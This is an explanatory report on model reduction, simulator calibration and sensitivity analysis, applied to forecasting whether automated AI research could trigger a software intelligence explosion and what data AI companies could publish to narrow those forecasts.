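In the example, the simpler formula is within about 2% of the original at every concentration in the data. White and colleagues describe how this method reduced the growth-factor model from 48 parameters to 18. The smaller model's eigenvalues spanned fewer than four powers of ten, compared with more than 16 for the full model, and all of the smaller model's parameter combinations had effects larger than the noise.

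*Manifold boundaries give "gray-box" approximations of complex models* (2016) stresses that the remaining parameters keep a known relation to the original mechanism, as k does to V and K. A formula fitted directly to the data would not show which processes it had merged or neglected. The method works only if the manifold has edges and those edges have edges of their own.

Evangelou and colleagues tested the boundary method on their 11-parameter model of a power generator. Engineers already simplify such models by hand, assuming that the fastest processes finish instantly. One of the generator's equations has a time constant of 0.06 seconds, so 50 time constants pass in the first three seconds after a disturbance. Setting the constant to zero replaces a differential equation with an algebraic one. The boundary method gave results consistent with this approach, as did a method that learned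 the important parameter combinations from simulated outputs without using the equations. The second method could help with simulators whose code is too complicated to analyse.

The simpler model can fail outside the chosen conditions. At a concentration of 100, the original reaction formula gives a rate of 67 and the reduced one gives 200. A generator model reduced to fit only the third to fifth seconds would fail in the same way. Inertia would be an obvious candidate for removal, but it strongly affects the first two seconds.

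Reducing the model also makes forecasts look more certain than the data justify. K = 20, with a slightly higher k, fits the reaction data about as well as K = 50, and it gives a rate of about 34 at a concentration of 100. The full model's ensemble would include both values of K. The reduced model would give a narrow range around 200, because it assumes that K is infinite.

For AI takeoff simulators, the outputs chosen in step 1 would determine which parameters remain. AI did very little research before 2025, so a reduction that preserved only the record up to then would remove the parameters that describe automation. If the reduction also had to preserve the forecast for 2030, those parameters would stay, along with their uncertainty. Kwa's eight-parameter model is easier to understand than the AI Futures Model, but having fewer parameters does not by itself make its dates more reliable.

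### Calibration runs for a network simulator

Modellers who can freely run experiments have a better option than removing parameters. *CALIPER* (Lahmer, Seibel and colleagues, 2026) calibrates a simulator of the networks that connect chips in supercomputers and AI data centres. It divides the inputs into three kinds. Known properties of the machine, such as the number of chips and the network layout, stay at their real values even if changing them would improve the fit. Quantities that exist mainly inside the simulator can be calibrated, but only within set limits. Behaviour that the simulator leaves out altogether counts as a gap in the model, and the other parameters are not used to hide it.

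Each group of calibration runs varies the message size and keeps the type of communication and the number and position of the chips fixed. An invented example shows why varying the size helps. Suppose a transfer takes a fixed delay plus a time proportional to the message size. If every test message is 1 megabyte and takes 30 microseconds, the delay could be 20 microseconds and the transfer 10, or the delay 10 and the transfer 20. For a 100-megabyte message, the two versions predict 1,020 and 2,010 microseconds. One run with a tiny message would show which is right, because almost all of its time is the delay.

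When the researchers fit several groups together, they minimise the error of the worst-fitting group, so a good fit in one group cannot offset a poor fit in another. They then freeze the parameters and test the simulator on measurements they did not use for fitting. On a machine at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany, the average error in these tests was below 5%.

Forecasters of AI progress could divide their parameters in the same way and hold back recent data for testing. But they cannot test under the conditions that matter most, because nobody has yet observed fully automated research.

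### Which unknown matters most for an explosion?

Tadepalli calculated which measurement would do most to settle whether automated research would cause a software intelligence explosion. He used the same 200,000 draws of input values, 49% of which produced an explosion. Each draw is scored 1 if it produced an explosion and 0 if it did not. The variance of the scores is p(1 − p), where p is the share of draws that produced an explosion, which gives 0.49 × 0.51, or about 0.25.

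The first-order Sobol index of an input is the share of this variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned that input exactly:

S = 1 − (average variance once the input is known) / (original variance).

For example, suppose an input is equally likely to be low or high, and 10% of draws explode when it is low and 90% when it is high. Half of all draws then explode, so the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Knowing the input reduces the variance to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 in either case, so the index is 1 − 0.09/0.25, or 64%.

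| What researchers learn exactly | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| Growth in efficiency | 45% |
| Growth in research staff | 11% |
| Spread of task lengths | 2% |
| How easily one research task can replace another | 2% |
| Software's share of time-horizon growth | 1% |
| Growth in time horizons | 0% |
| Everything except growth in efficiency | 24% |

The 45% and the 24% leave 31%, which would disappear only if researchers learned both efficiency growth and the other inputs. Such an interaction arises whenever an outcome requires more than one condition. If a prize requires heads on two coins, each coin alone accounts for a third of the variance, and the last third depends on the combination.

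Even perfect knowledge of efficiency growth would not settle whether an explosion happens. It would remove 45% of the variance, which is roughly like moving from a 49% chance of an explosion to either 16% or 84%. The measurement might also need to be very precise, because the baseline estimate is close to the threshold. With research staff growing at Tadepalli's baseline rate, the efficiency condition holds if efficiency improves more than 2.36-fold a year, and the baseline estimate is 2.51-fold. Tadepalli's preferred source, which tracks the falling price of running AI models, gives 3.22-fold, but the 90% interval is 1.54 to 6.75.

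Sobol indices depend on the ranges that the researcher gives the inputs. Efficiency growth scores so highly partly because published estimates of it differ by a factor of ten. The indices also cover only what the model contains. Tadepalli's model leaves out computing power for experiments, so its indices cannot show how useful it would be to learn how much a shortage of that computing power would slow research.

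The ranking would also change if the question changed. Growth in time horizons scores zero here because its range is fairly narrow and the capability condition usually holds regardless of its value, but it strongly affects the date in the AI Futures Model. To estimate how soon an explosion would come, researchers would also need the size of the exponents in the law of research, which cannot be determined from Tadepalli's returns ratios.

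### What AI companies could publish

Much of the missing information is probably in AI companies' records. Cunningham and colleagues listed data that the companies could share. They consider three unknowns the most important: how fast algorithms improve inside the companies, how research spending is divided among people, data and different uses of computing power, and how much AI models contribute to research. The table gives some of their requests.

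| Quantity | Public evidence | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in algorithms | Estimates range from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year | Training computing power of models since 2024 |
| Research staff | Total headcount grows 2- to 3-fold a year | Separate figures for researchers and engineers, by seniority |
| Computing power for experiments | Estimates of its share of research computing | Spending by research area, over time |
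| Running AI models for research | Almost none | Spending by research area, over time |
| AI's contribution to research | Staff surveys and benchmarks | Trials, and AI performance on real training problems |

A result from economics says how to weight the inputs to research. If a company divides its budget efficiently, a 1% increase in an input raises research effort by 1% times that input's share of spending. Total effort therefore grows at the average growth rate of the inputs, weighted by spending.

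The share of research spending that goes to running AI models could considerably change the estimated return to research. Cunningham's team had no data on spending shares, so they assumed that total research effort grows threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If running AI models now takes 5% of research spending and is still growing 100-fold every six months, total effort is growing 4.5-fold a year, and the team's estimated return would fall from 1 to about 0.73. If the share is 1%, the estimate would fall only to 0.93.

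Tadepalli points to another unpublished record, Anthropic's division of its model research into 378 categories of task. Anthropic weighted the categories by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one, but published only the totals. With the full list, researchers could measure the automated share of work directly instead of inferring it from time horizons.

### Trials that vary labour or computing power

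The inputs recorded in spending data still mostly grow together. Cunningham and colleagues therefore propose that companies randomly assign different amounts of labour and experimental computing power to their research teams. They recognise that this would be expensive, and suggest giving the teams extra AI labour instead of extra people.

The elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power would be easier to estimate from a large change in labour than from a small one. With equal weights on the two inputs, doubling the labour raises research effort by 33% if the elasticity is 0.5, by 41% if it is 1 and by 46% if it is 2. These results are too close to distinguish reliably with a 10% measurement error. A tenfold increase would multiply effort by 1.8, 3.2 and 4.3, which are much easier to tell apart. Such a large increase is more practical with AI labour than with human labour,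 but the result would apply to people only if both kinds of labour depend on experiments to a similar degree.

A cheaper proposal is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both, and to estimate the elasticity of substitution from their answers. If the elasticity is 0.5, doubling either input alone multiplies effort by 1.33, and 1.33 × 1.33 is 1.78, less than the factor of 2 from doubling both. If it is 2, the product is about 2.12, which is more than 2. The managers' guesses would have to be accurate to within a few per cent, which seems optimistic.

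Cunningham's team also wants randomised trials of how much a more capable model raises researchers' productivity. They put the threshold for a self-sustaining acceleration at about 15% more research effort per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and their rough estimate of the actual increase is 9%. Suppose a trial gives half the teams a better model, and output typically varies by about 50% between similar teams. Separating 9% from 15% by two standard errors would take about 700 teams in each group if the two models are one point apart on the index, but only 28 in each group if they are five points apart.

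The trial would measure the teams' productivity, which is only part of a company's total research effort. Comparing models that are far apart would also give an average gain per point, which would hide any recent rise.

Such trials carry the risk that White and colleagues found in cell biology. Current simulators have never had to reproduce the results of a team with a hundred times its usual labour and no extra computing power, and perhaps no parameter setting would fit them. Forecasters would then have to change the equations, and the range of dates might widen before it narrowed.
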